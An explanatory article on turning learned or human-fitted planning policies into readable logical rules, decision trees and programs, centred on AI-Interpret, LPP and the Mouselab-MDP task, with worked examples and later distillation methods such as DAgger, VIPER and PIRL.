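# Turning a Learned Planning Policy into Readable Rules to Inspect a Person's Decision Criteria

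## What does it mean to turn a planning policy into rules?

A planning policy is a function that takes what a planner has seen so far and returns either the next piece of information to look at or the decision to stop looking and act. A computer can learn such a policy by trial and error, or researchers can fit one to a person's recorded choices. In both cases the policy is usually a huge table or a list of numerical weights, and few readers could tell from it what the strategy is. Turning the policy into rules means finding a short logical statement that leads to nearly the same choices and that a person can check, argue with, or follow. An example is "look at the final destinations until one of them shows the top prize".

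Much of the research on rules for planning comes from Falk Lieder and co-workers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) introduced AI-Interpret, an algorithm that turns machine-learned policies into rules. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder, 2021) extended it into Human-Interpret, which starts from what people did. Both algorithms use a few ideas from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents can learn from rewards.

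### States, actions and policies

The basic model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a task in which an agent makes repeated choices. An MDP has five parts: a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of reaching each next state after an action, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

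A policy, written π, maps each state to an action or to a probability for each possible action. Probabilities matter for modelling people, who rarely do exactly the same thing twice. The return of a policy is the discounted sum of the rewards collected by following it, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

A demonstration is a recorded pair of a state and the action chosen in it. Imitation learning means finding a policy that reproduces a set of demonstrations. It needs only examples of the original policy's choices, so it works on a neural network, a table of values or a record of mouse clicks. When the imitating policy is deliberately simpler than the original, the process is a kind of distillation.

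### Planning as a series of decisions

In an ordinary MDP, actions change the world, such as turning left or buying a ticket. Planning comes before those actions and also takes time and effort. Someone planning a road trip has to decide which towns to read about, in what order, and when to stop reading and drive. Each choice depends on what they have learned so far.

In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) describe the general form of this problem, in which an agent judges whether further computation is worth the better decision it may bring. They model it as another MDP, the metalevel Markov decision process. The states are belief states, meaning what the planner knows at a given moment. The actions are computations, here acts of looking something up, plus a special action, ⊥, that ends planning. The transition function describes how each computation changes what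 the planner knows. Each computation has a negative reward, and the reward for stopping is the expected value of the best plan given what the planner knows.

Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, write the long-run value of performing computation c in belief state b as

Q(b, c) = E[ r(b, c) + max Q(b′, c′) ]

Here r(b, c) is the immediate metalevel reward, b′ is the resulting belief state, and the maximum is over the computations c′ available in b′. The optimal policy always takes the computation with the highest Q, and it stops when stopping has the highest Q.

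*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), which applies the same formalism to reasoning in language models, explains that computations are not rated individually because the value of exploring one branch depends on whether the planner will go on to explore others. The formalism also applies well beyond route planning. In *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026), the state is the entire transcript of computations and their results, so the model still applies when no shorter summary of the planner's knowledge exists, though one does exist for the task below.

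### The Mouselab-MDP task

People's planning can't be observed directly. It is hard to infer from their final decisions, because many different ways of planning lead to the same choice, and their own accounts of how they plan can be incomplete or wrong. Psychologists studying choices between gambles faced the same problem decades ago and developed Mouselab, a computer task that hides the relevant information until the participant clicks on it. Mouselab-MDP extends the idea to choices that take several steps.

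The version used in most of this research is a tree of 12 nodes, each with a hidden reward. From the start, the player can move to any of three nodes. Each of these leads to one further node, which branches to two end nodes, so there are six possible paths. This layout is called the "3-1-2 structure". Before moving, the player can click on any number of nodes, in any order, to reveal their rewards for a fee of 1 each. The player then moves along one path with the arrow keys and scores the sum of the three rewards on that path minus the fees.

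The task has three environments, which differ only in where the large rewards and losses can be. The four values in each cell of the table are equally likely. Callaway, Lieder and colleagues tested people in all three environments in *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*.

| Environment | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing variance | −4, −2, +2, +4 | −8, −4, +4, +8 | −48, −24, +24, +48 |
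| Decreasing variance | −48, −24, +24, +48 | −8, −4, +4, +8 | −4, −2, +2, +4 |
| Constant variance | −10, −5, +5, +10 | −10, −5, +5, +10 | −10, −5, +5, +10 |

The best node to open first depends on the environment. Every set of values averages zero, so before the first click all six paths have an expected value of 0. If the player may open only one node before moving, they should take a path through it if its value is positive and otherwise take a different path, which still has an expected value of 0. With increasing variance, opening an end node is worth (24 + 48) / 4 = 18 points on average, before the fee of 1. Opening a second-step node is worth 3 points, and a first-step node 1.5. With constant variance, opening any node is worth 3.75 points, so no first click is better than another.

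This calculation looks only one click ahead. Hay and colleagues studied this kind of "myopic" policy and found that it tends to stop too early, because changing one's mind often takes more than one computation. If a player in the constant environment has already found a +10, one click in an unopened branch can at best match it, so the myopic calculation gives that click no value, even though two good values in a row would change the player's choice. Hay and colleagues also proved that whenever the myopic policy continues computing, the optimal policy does too, so the myopic policy never stops too late.

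In one round with increasing variance, the player opens an end node on the left branch and finds −24. The belief state is now "one node shows −24, eleven are hidden", and the best path still has an expected value of 0. The player opens the other end node on the left and finds +24, which raises the best path's expected value to 24. They then open an end node on the right, find +48, and stop. After deducting 3 points for the three clicks, their expected score is 48 − 3 = 45. The path to the +48 passes through two unopened nodes, which hold −2 and +4, so the actual score is 47. The round produces four demonstrations, three of belief states in which the player clicked and one of a belief state in which they stopped.

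Stopping at the +48 was right. No single further click could make another path look better. Callaway and colleagues found that the optimal policy for this environment also stops there, without checking the nodes in between. If it finds no +48, it opens all six ends. If one end beats all the others, it goes straight to that end. Otherwise, it works backward from the ends until one path is ahead.

The policy behind that short description covers a very large number of belief states. The AI-Interpret paper by Skirzyński and colleagues gives the number as 4 to the power of 12, more than 16 million, but this counts only trees in which every node is open. If each node can also be "still hidden", the total is 5 to the power of 12, about 244 million. A table with a line for each state would describe the policy completely but would be too long to be useful to a reader.

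Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies*, treat each click as a sign of one planning operation, but they grant that clicks are indirect evidence and that having to click might change how people normally decide. The clicks do at least respond sensibly to the task. In the experiments on resource-rational planning, people's first click went to an end node 95.0 percent of the time with increasing variance, and to a first-step node 99.7 percent of the time with decreasing variance.

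### Predicates, formulas and trees

The building block of a rule is the predicate, a yes-or-no test on a belief state and a candidate click. Three are enough for a useful example, which comes from the Human-Interpret paper:

- `is_observed`: the player has already opened this node.
- `is_leaf`: this node is at the end of a path.
- `is_max_observed`: the highest possible reward, 48, has already turned up.

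A propositional rule joins such tests with "and", "or" and "not". As a formula, the example is:

`not is_observed AND is_leaf AND not is_max_observed`

The same rule as a decision tree, for any node the player is thinking of opening:

```
Is this node already open?
├─ yes: don't click it
└─ no: Is it at the end of a path?
       ├─ no: don't click it
       └─ yes: Has a 48 turned up?
               ├─ yes: don't click it
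               └─ no: click it
```

Written as a sentence, the rule is "open end nodes that are still hidden, until you find a 48." The word "until" makes this a short procedure, with an order of events that is only implicit in the formula.

We can turn the formula back into a policy by testing it on every node in the current belief state. The policy chooses with equal probability among the nodes for which the formula is true, and stops if there are none. In the round above, the formula was true of all six end nodes at the start, five after the first click, four after the second, and none once the 48 appeared.

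Most strategies need an "or", so the general format is disjunctive normal form (DNF), in which "and" joins predicates into groups and "or" joins the groups. Skirzyński and colleagues describe a player who opens the three first-step nodes and then clicks without any visible pattern. The DNF for this strategy has two groups. The first is true of any unopened first-step node, and the second is true of any unopened node once all three first-step nodes are open. In a decision tree, each group corresponds to a route from the top question down to "click it", so people can convert one form into the other.

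Short rules can omit some of what the policy does. The three-predicate rule stops when all six ends are open, whereas the optimal policy sometimes continues, working backward to break a tie. The two can differ only when none of the six ends holds a 48, which happens in (3/4)⁶, or about 18 percent, of rounds. Whether that difference matters depends on what the rule is for.

### Where the policy comes from, and where errors enter

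One use is teaching. A computer works out the optimal policy for a task without drawing on any person's habits, and an algorithm such as AI-Interpret turns the policy into a rule that people receive as advice. A good rule for teaching is one that people can follow and that performs nearly as well as the original policy, even if it leaves out some of the finer choices.

The other use is to describe how people plan. Researchers fit a policy to people's recorded clicks, and the rule is supposed to show what those people were doing, including their mistakes. An optimal policy is a poor substitute for a fitted one, as the constant-variance experiment of Callaway and colleagues shows. Participants strongly preferred to open first-step nodes before second-step ones (72.6 percent to 10.0 percent), although both orders are equally good under the optimal policy. About 45 percent of people's planning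 steps were suboptimal, yet their planning as a whole achieved 86.8 percent of the highest possible value. So a policy can score close to what people score and still plan differently.

A high score can be a fault in a rule meant to describe how a person plans. Skirzyński and colleagues imagine a person whose policy earns a hundredth of what the optimal policy earns. A rule that earned half the optimum would earn fifty times as much as the person's policy. It would be decent advice, but a bad description of how that person plans.

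Description also involves more steps, from the person to a model of the person and from the model to a rule. Either step can introduce errors. The fitted policy may misrepresent the clicks, for instance by lumping together people who plan in different ways. The rule may then misrepresent the fitted policy, because the rule is too short or because the predicate vocabulary, the set of tests from which rules may be built, lacks the tests needed to describe what the policy does. Fidelity, the match between rule and policy, covers only the second step, so the policy's fit to the person has to be checked against the clicks.

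A description can agree fully with the fitted model but much less with people's planning steps, or the reverse. One description produced by Human-Interpret said, in effect, "do not click". Its agreement with its fitted model was 1.0, but only 46 percent of the planning steps taken by people in that group agreed with it. The mismatch was between the people and the model, so rewording the rule could not have fixed it. Another description allowed random clicking or stopping at any time. It agreed with every step people took because it ruled nothing out, but its agreement with its own model was 0.53.

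## How does an algorithm find a short logical rule for a policy?

The rule "Open end nodes until you find a 48" uses only three predicates, and someone who had watched a few rounds could probably guess it. A computer has to search for it among all the rules its vocabulary allows. The experiments with AI-Interpret used a vocabulary of 14,206 predicates. If each can appear with or without "not" in front, there are about 3.8 trillion ways to join three of them with "and", before counting rules that use "or". Testing them all isn't practical, so the algorithm needs a way to build good rules without first listing the bad ones.

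AI-Interpret takes its solution from an earlier method, Logical Program Policies (LPP). Silver, Allen and colleagues (2019) introduced LPP in *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies* for a different purpose, which was to have a computer learn a game from one to five demonstrations. Their six games take place on grids, and every move is a click on one cell. In one game, the player fences in a sheep. In another, a version of Nim, two players take matches from two piles. As in Mouselab-MDP, the problem is to learn which clicks are right given what is on the screen.

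### Turning clicks into a yes-or-no problem

LPP represents a rule as a classifier, h(s, a), which equals 1 if action a is acceptable in state s and 0 if it isn't. As with the three-predicate rule earlier, the policy it induces picks with equal probability among the accepted actions:

π(a | s) = h(s, a) / (number of actions that h accepts in s)

Silver and colleagues chose this form because a demonstrator may pick at random among equally good moves. If h accepts no action, LPP chooses at random among all actions, whereas a Mouselab rule would stop planning.

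LPP learns h from positive and negative examples. Each demonstration is a positive example, and the same state paired with each action the demonstrator didn't choose is a negative example. Some of the negative labels are wrong, since an action that wasn't chosen may have been just as good. Silver and colleagues accept this because they expect such cases to be a small fraction of the total. That expectation is less safe in Mouselab-MDP. At the start of a round with increasing variance, all six end nodes are equally good, so when a policy opens one of them, the other five good clicks are labeled negative. Someone who has the policy can look up which clicks tie for best and remove them from the negative examples, but a log of a person's clicks doesn't contain that information.

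The algorithm next runs every predicate on every example, turning each example into a row of ones and zeros. From then on, it works only with the rows. If a chosen click and a rejected click have identical rows, no rule built from these predicates can classify both correctly.

Separating positive rows from negative ones is a standard problem, and Silver and colleagues use off-the-shelf software that fits a decision tree. The software works greedily: it picks the question that best separates the positive and negative rows, repeats this within each resulting group, and never revisits an earlier question. The routes through the tree that end in "yes" together give the rule in disjunctive normal form.

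This saves a lot of work in Nim, where clicking on a match removes it and every match above it, and whoever takes the last match wins. The winning tactic is to make the two piles level, and the rule for it combines six predicates. A set of 108 candidate predicates can form more than 13.5 billion rules of that size or smaller. Silver and colleagues ran a program that searched through whole rules for six hours without finding a winning one. LPP found one in about a second on a laptop, after looking at fewer than 100 predicates. It only has to list predicates, because the tree combines them into rules.

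### A worked example

The table covers the earlier round with increasing variance, in which the player opened three end nodes, found −24, +24 and +48, and stopped. It shows two candidate clicks at each of the four decisions. Three of the four predicates are familiar. The fourth is true if the node's "twin", the other end node on the same branch, is already open.

| Rewards seen so far | Candidate click | Already open? | End node? | 48 seen? | Twin open? | Policy |
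|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | a left end | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | chosen |
| none | left first-step node | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | rejected |
| −24 | the other left end | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | chosen |
| −24 | the same left end again | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | rejected |
| −24, +24 | a right end | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | chosen |
| −24, +24 | left second-step node | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | rejected |
| −24, +24, +48 | the other right end | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | rejected |
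| −24, +24, +48 | a middle end | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | rejected |

"Is it an end node?" is a good first question because the two clicks with the answer "no" were both rejected. "Has a 48 turned up?" is equally good because it separates out the last two rows, which were also both rejected. If the software breaks the tie by choosing the end-node question, six clicks remain, three chosen and three rejected. Asking about the 48 then removes two of the rejected clicks, and asking whether the node is already open removes the third.

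These are the questions of the tree shown earlier for this rule, in a different order. Only one route ends in "click it", so the rule has a single group of predicates:

`is_leaf AND not is_max_observed AND not is_observed`

In words, the rule is to inspect unobserved final nodes until a 48 appears. The algorithm leaves out the question about twins because the answer is "yes" equally often for chosen and rejected clicks, and the other three questions are enough to classify every row.

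The last two rows are there because the player stopped. Without them, the "48 seen?" column would contain only zeros, so the tree couldn't use it, and the rule would be "open the end nodes", with no "until" condition. The recordings therefore have to include when planning ended as well as the clicks.

The table also leaves out the end nodes that the policy could just as well have opened. If they were included as rejected clicks, the row pattern 0, 1, 0, 0 would cover two chosen clicks and twelve rejected ones, and a tree that labels each group by majority would reject all fourteen. The remaining rule would be to open an end node only if its twin is open, which would make a first click impossible.

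### Why simpler rules win

With enough predicates, some tree will fit a few rounds by accident. LPP guards against this by scoring each rule with Bayes' theorem:

p(rule | demonstrations) ∝ p(rule) × ∏ π(a | s)

The product on the right is the likelihood, the probability that someone following the rule would have made exactly the recorded choices. It favours specific rules, because a rule that accepts many actions gives each of them a small probability. The prior, p(rule), is the product of the prior probabilities of the predicates in the rule. Each is below 1, so every additional predicate makes the prior smaller.

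Suppose every predicate has a prior probability of 1/100, and the algorithm compares the rule above with a shorter one, "open any hidden node until a 48 appears". In the example round, the three clicks have probabilities of 1/6, 1/5 and 1/4 under the longer rule, and 1/12, 1/11 and 1/10 under the shorter one. The round is therefore 11 times as probable under the longer rule, but the extra predicate divides that rule's prior probability by 100, so the shorter rule is still more probable overall. After a second round of the same kind, the longer rule becomes the more probable one, because the evidence for it has grown to a factor of 11 × 11 = 121 while the division by 100 applies only once.

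In LPP, each predicate is a small program in a language with five building blocks, such as "look at the clicked cell" or "scan in this direction until one of two conditions holds". A probabilistic grammar assigns each program a probability. For example, a test on a cell two places away is a hundred times less probable than the same test on the adjacent cell, so the prior favours rules that test nearby cells. LPP goes through the predicates from most to least probable. At each step it fits trees with the predicates listed so far, five times with different random seeds, and keeps the 25 best-scoring rules it has found.

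Silver and colleagues tested how much the prior's preference for simple rules contributes by removing it. The full method won every test instance of all six games. With a prior that treated all rules alike, the success rate fell to 44 percent in a game based on a chess checkmate and to 78 percent in one about trapping a rabbit, but stayed perfect in the other four. With a prior that counted predicates without regard to their complexity, the results were somewhat better, but the success rate still fell to 78 percent in two games. The games that took the most searching were among the four that stayed perfect under the uniform prior. LPP needed up to 10,000 predicates for three of those four, and fewer than 1,000 for each of the two where the success rate fell. A neural network working from the same predicates did much worse than LPP, winning every instance of Nim but none in two of the other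 games.

### Why the best-fitting rule may not be readable

LPP needed five or fewer demonstrations to play perfectly on new boards in every game. Two kinds of convolutional neural network needed between 100 and 1,000 demonstrations to match this in Nim, and between 500 and 5,000 in the checkmate game.

A rule for inspecting a policy has to be readable as well as win. LPP's best rules for the six games contain between 9 and 97 predicates, and few people would read a rule with 97 predicates to the end. Some of the predicates are redundant. In a game where the player has to build a stack of blocks under a falling parachutist, part of the rule requires the clicked cell to be empty and also not to be a green button, though an empty cell can't be a button. Silver and colleagues attribute such redundancy to the greedy tree and suggest pruning the rules afterwards. LPP also plays by combining the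 votes of its 25 rules, weighted by their scores, whereas someone who wants an explanation needs one rule.

A more serious difficulty is that the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the recorded actions, so if a rule rejects even one of them, the whole set of demonstrations has a probability of 0. Silver and colleagues corrupted the Nim demonstrations with random moves, one in five on average. When the likelihood made no allowance for mistakes, LPP used up its search budget without finding a rule that fit. Allowing a very small probability of error solved the problem. When they allowed a large one, LPP chose overly simple rules and counted every move that didn't fit them as a mistake.

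An optimal planning policy makes no mistakes, but it causes a similar problem. In about one in eight rounds with increasing variance, no 48 appears and the policy has to work backward to break a tie between branches. A rule that also covers those clicks has to be longer, so if only short rules are allowed, none fits all the demonstrations and LPP returns nothing useful.

### AI-Interpret: choosing which demonstrations to explain

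AI-Interpret's answer is to give up on some of the demonstrations. In the AI-Interpret paper, Skirzyński and colleagues set the goal as a constrained optimisation. Let D be the set of demonstrations from a policy π, let ψ be a candidate rule with the induced policy π_ψ, and let J be the expected return of a policy. The algorithm looks for the rule that will

maximise the number of demonstrations in D that ψ reproduces,

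subject to: no conjunction in ψ has more than d predicates, and J(π_ψ) / J(π) ≥ α.

The limit d keeps each "and" group short enough to read. The second constraint sets a minimum return ratio, α, so that the algorithm can't buy brevity by discarding the choices on which the policy's success depends. The search then goes as follows:

1. Compute the row of truth values for every demonstration.
2. Group the demonstrations by hierarchical clustering, which starts with small groups and keeps merging the most similar ones. Demonstrations with similar rows end up in the same cluster.
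3. Give each cluster C a value, V(C), which is higher the better a simple rule can describe the demonstrations in it.
4. Run LPP on all the demonstrations, with conjunctions no longer than d, and estimate the return of the resulting rule.
5. If that fails to give an acceptable rule, drop the cluster with the lowest value and try again with the rest.
6. Among the acceptable rules, return the one with the fewest predicates.

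Clustering matters because the awkward demonstrations tend to resemble each other. The tie-breaking clicks all involve hidden nodes in the middle of the tree, when every end is open and no 48 has appeared. They have the same values on many predicates where ordinary clicks have different values, so they are likely to form their own clusters. Dropping those clusters removes only that kind of situation from the data.

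Discarding demonstrations at random would be much less efficient. About eight of 64 rounds with increasing variance contain tie-breaking clicks. Randomly halving the set three times leaves eight rounds, and the chance that none contains a tie-breaking click is only a little better than one in three. It also discards seven-eighths of the useful demonstrations.

In the main experiments, Skirzyński and colleagues used 64 demonstration runs, a vocabulary of 14,206 predicates, α = 0.7 and d = 5. In the increasing-variance environment, each run yields a little over four demonstrations, so 64 runs supply roughly 300, or one for almost every 50 predicates. With so few demonstrations per predicate, many predicates will match the policy's choices by coincidence, so the choice of rule depends heavily on the preference for simple rules.

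The limit of five predicates applies to each conjunction, not to the whole rule. A tree five questions deep can have 16 separate routes to "click it", which would make a rule of 80 predicates. The last step favours short rules overall by choosing the rule with the fewest predicates.

The return ratio of 0.7 is also fairly easy to reach. With increasing variance, a player who opens all 12 nodes loses 12 points in fees but can still go to the best end, which is worth about 43 points on average. That player scores at least 31, against about 40 for the optimal policy, or more than three-quarters of the optimum, without any strategy for choosing which nodes to open. AI-Interpret would be unlikely to return "open everything" as its rule, because that rule contradicts every demonstration in which the policy stopped early. The demonstrations therefore do more than α to make the rule resemble the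 policy, and α mainly screens out rules that plan badly.

### How much does the clustering contribute?

Skirzyński and colleagues tested whether the clustering was necessary with an ablation study, which measures the effect of removing or replacing one part of a system. They ran three versions on 12 benchmark problems. The full algorithm dropped clusters in order of value. The second version had no clustering and instead randomly halved the data after each failure. The third used LPP alone, which has to explain every demonstration.

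| Version | Average performance (% of optimal) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Interpret | 87.3% | 100% |
| Random halving of the demonstrations | 31.1% | 37.5% |
| LPP alone | 19.5% | 26.7% |

The differences are large, and they seem to come mostly from failed runs, since the simpler versions found no rule in most cases. If a failed run counts as zero, the successful runs averaged about 83 percent of optimal with random halving and about 73 percent with LPP alone, which isn't so far below 87.3.

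This is good evidence that AI-Interpret can find short rules because it chooses which data to leave out, since randomly halving the data helped only a little. The study doesn't show that the algorithm would succeed as reliably elsewhere. The researchers tested it on the kind of planning problems they had built the vocabulary for, and compared it with reduced versions of the same method.

The rule can omit part of what the policy does, because the algorithm drops clusters that a simple rule describes badly, whether or not they are important. The return ratio offers some protection, since dropping a situation that matters a lot for the score will push the ratio below α. But a situation that is rare or affects the score little can disappear from the rule unnoticed. To find out what is missing, a reader would also have to look at the discarded demonstrations.

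### Does it work for neural networks?

The policies in these experiments came from dynamic programming, a method that computes the value of every action exactly by working backward from the states where no decisions remain. Skirzyński and colleagues left policies from deep neural networks to future work.

The method still applies to such policies, because imitation learning needs only a policy's recorded choices. AI-Interpret's only other requirement is a simulation of the task, which it uses to measure how well the rule performs. However, a trained network's choices may be harder to describe than an exact policy's. An exact policy deviates from a simple rule for a reason, such as breaking a tie. A trained network may also deviate because of small errors left over from training, which may not form neat clusters.

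The predicates also have to be computed from the policy's input. This is easy in Mouselab-MDP, where the belief state shows whether a 48 has turned up, but it takes more work when the input is a raw image, as it is for many neural networks. Silver and colleagues ran a small trial with the Atari game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. The demonstrator was a simple hand-written policy, but the states were screen images. The researchers converted the images into grids of numbers, replaced one of the five building blocks of their language, and restricted the predicates to the colours of the ball and paddle. They call that last step a "problem-specific hack". Even then, the search went through 120,000 predicates, compared with at most 10,000 for each of the grid games.

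The resulting rule matched the demonstrator's score in all ten test games over 500 frames, the length of the demonstration. When the games continued, the rule earned an average reward of 8.8 before losing the ball, with wide variation, whereas the demonstrator could keep the ball in play for several thousand frames. A rule can therefore fully reproduce a short recording without capturing everything in the original policy.

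### Where the predicates come from

Everything so far assumes that someone has already written the predicates. For AI-Interpret, the researchers wrote them by hand for planning tasks on trees of hidden rewards. Many are simple tests of a single node, like those in the worked example. But planning strategies often depend on comparisons between nodes, which are hard to express in propositional logic because it can only join complete yes-or-no statements and cannot express "for every node" or "there is a node such that".

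AI-Interpret gets around this by putting the comparison inside the predicate, using two constructions named "among" and "all". An "among" predicate checks whether the candidate node stands out within the group of nodes that pass some test, such as whether it is one of the deepest of the nodes that are still hidden. An "all" predicate checks whether every node that passes one test also passes another, such as whether all the end nodes are open. The program goes through the nodes and returns a single yes or no, so the decision tree can treat its results as one more column of ones and zeros.

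This lets short rules express much more. A player who clicks only on nodes that are "among the hidden nodes, one of the deepest" will open the six ends, then the second-step nodes, then the first-step nodes. That one predicate describes the whole order and would work for a tree of any size. Silver and colleagues make a similar point about chess. A queen's diagonal may be any length, so a single program with a loop can check whether it is clear, but a relation between a fixed number of squares can't.

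The constructions also make the vocabulary grow quickly, because they are built from other predicates. A list of 100 simple tests gives 9,900 ordered pairs, even before adding a "not" or a third test. Rule length also becomes a less reliable guide to how hard a rule is to read. "Among the hidden nodes, one of the deepest" and "this node is open" each count as one predicate, but to apply the first, a reader has to keep a whole set of nodes in mind. A conjunction of five such predicates would satisfy the limit d = 5 and still be hard to follow.

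The main drawback of a hand-made vocabulary is that it doesn't transfer. In the Human-Interpret paper, Skirzyński and colleagues write that applying their approach to a new problem, such as choosing between several gambles, requires new experiments and a new dictionary of predicates. Silver and colleagues regard the need to engineer each predicate as the main weakness of logical policies, and they designed their small language to avoid it. They used the same five building blocks for all six of their games. But the resulting predicates are instructions for scanning a grid, which a reader has to translate into ideas like "the piles are level". A hand-made predicate such as `is_leaf` already stands for a familiar idea, and Human-Interpret's dictionary pairs each predicate with a plain English phrase.

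The vocabulary also limits which of a decision-maker's criteria can appear in the rule. Suppose a player always starts on the left side of the tree. If no predicate distinguishes left from right, the rule will treat all end nodes alike and omit this habit.

Predicates that always agree within a task cause a different problem. With increasing variance, "this node is at the end of a path" and "this node could hide a 48" are true of exactly the same nodes. If both are in the vocabulary, their columns are identical, so the demonstrations provide no evidence for one over the other, and the algorithm chooses by its prior or by chance. The two resulting rules would agree on every click in that environment but give opposite advice with decreasing variance, where the 48s are at the first step.

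## What other readable forms can a neural policy take, and when do they stop being readable?

AI-Interpret relies on predicates handwritten for the task. Most methods for making a neural network's policy readable instead fit a decision tree whose questions are about the network's own inputs, such as "is the pole leaning more than two degrees to the left?" With enough questions, such a tree can imitate almost any policy, but few people can understand a tree with thousands of them.

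### Letting the tree act and correcting it

The simplest approach is to record the network's choices and fit a tree to them once, but the recordings contain only situations that the network reaches. A tree that makes a small mistake may reach a situation the recordings don't cover, make a worse mistake there, and move even further from the recorded situations. In Mouselab-MDP with increasing variance, for example, the optimal policy never opens a first-step node while any end node is still hidden. If a tree does so by mistake, it reaches a belief state that the recordings don't include.

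The standard remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and tested on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as ordinary imitation with a loop added. For a network and a tree, the loop works like this:

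1. Run the network and record each state with the action it chose.
2. Fit a tree to the recordings.
3. Let the tree act, and record the states it reaches.
4. Look up what the network would have done in those states, and add the answers to the recordings.
5. Fit a new tree to everything collected so far, and return to step 3.

Step 4 requires a teacher that can supply an action for any state, such as a network or a policy fitted to a person's clicks. A log of the clicks only covers the states the person reached, so DAgger can't work from the log alone. A fitted policy can supply actions for the other states, but nobody can check those actions against the person's behaviour.

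### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats every disagreement between tree and network alike, which tends to produce large trees. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which also uses the network's estimates of how good each action is. It gives each state s the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the expected score from state s under the network's policy, Q(s, a) is the expected score if the first action is a, and the minimum is over all available actions. The weight is how much expected score the worst action in that state would lose. In each round of the DAgger loop, VIPER samples states in proportion to their weights to form a new training set, then fits an ordinary decision tree to it.

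The weights can differ greatly within one task. At the start of a Mouselab round with increasing variance, the optimal policy has an expected score of about 40 and stopping at once earns 0, so the weight is about 40. After a click reveals a 48, the worst mistake is a useless click that loses 1 point, so the weight is 1. A tree fitted with these weights will tend to choose correctly at the start but may stop at the wrong point. This weighting is sensible for a controller, but less so for describing a person, because needless clicks are part of how the person plans.

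Bastani and colleagues justify the weighting with an artificial task in which the best possible score is T, the number of steps. One policy disagrees with the optimal policy in only a few steps but scores zero. Another disagrees in a large share of the steps but scores within 1 point of T. Weighting disagreements by how much they lower the score favours the second policy, whereas simply counting them favours the first.

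VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. They scored perfectly in the video game Pong (given the positions of the ball and paddle rather than the screen image), in a simplified Pong, and in cart-pole, where the player balances a pole on a moving cart. Bastani and colleagues cared more about proving how the trees behave than about readability. In the simplified Pong, each leaf of the tree moves the paddle in a fixed way, so an automatic solver can check every possible course of play. The solver found a starting position from which the tree misses the ball. After making the paddle slightly longer, the researchers could prove that the tree never loses.

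*MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents that act together. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree trained to imitate a network will perform poorly if it can't approximate the network well, and proposes learning the tree directly from the task. This may produce a better tree, but it won't explain how a particular network or person decides.

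### Searching for programs

Programs can do arithmetic and refer to past observations, which ordinary decision trees can't. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (PIRL), Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for programs that drive a simulated racing car. They first wrote a "sketch", a grammar that limits the program's form. It allowed "if" statements that switch between standard engineering controllers, and left the conditions and numbers open.

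The search starts from a trained network. At each step, it tries programs similar to the current one, shorter ones first, tunes their numbers, and keeps the program whose outputs are closest to the network's in a set of recorded situations. It then drives with that program and adds to the set some of the situations the car gets into. As in DAgger, this covers situations the program might reach but the network never does, such as steering into a wall. Verma and colleagues imitate the network because a small change to a program can change its reward erratically, which makes searching by reward alone difficult.

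The program they print for the accelerator simplifies to this:

```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40
acceleration = 3.97 × (target − engine speed now)
             + 0.01 × (sum of the last five such gaps)
             + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − engine speed now)
```

The program uses only two of the car's 29 sensors, and a reader can see that the target engine speed is slightly higher when the car is almost exactly centred. But no driver could do this arithmetic while driving. The sketch also fixed most of the program's form in advance, much as a predicate vocabulary does for a rule. The programs could complete a lap. They drove more smoothly than the network and transferred better to new tracks, but they didn't perform as well.

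Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, showed that a separate search for a program isn't always necessary. Each unit in a ReLU network outputs zero until a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, so a small network is equivalent to a decision tree that tests weighted sums. Orfanos and Lelis trained such networks in the usual way and translated them into programs, which did at least as well as those from PIRL searches and often much better. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also covers a 2024 method that produces Python programs people can edit.

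### How large do the trees get?

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) describes a decision tree distilled from a neural network that relieves overloaded power lines by changing how they connect at substations. The tree is 18 questions deep and has 199 nodes, including 100 leaves, the maximum allowed. Dmitruka and Freivalds also fitted a random forest, which combines the outputs of many trees. The forest has 100 trees and 190,628 nodes, but it and the single tree each kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the network.

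The single tree is easier to read than its depth suggests. One leaf near the top covers 89.6 percent of the samples, so in most cases a reader reaches the recommended action within about three questions. The other 99 leaves cover the remaining 10.4 percent. The tree can be this readable because the network mostly chooses from a few of its 219 available actions, so the tree mainly has to represent when to use each of those few.

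*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) studies simulated drones that exchange messages while looking for targets. Each drone's tree has about 1,800 internal nodes at a depth of 15, and about 4,200 at a depth of 20. A person can follow one decision through 15 questions, but can't understand the whole policy that way. For human auditors, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting the branches that lead to likely collisions, which have 8 to 15 nodes.

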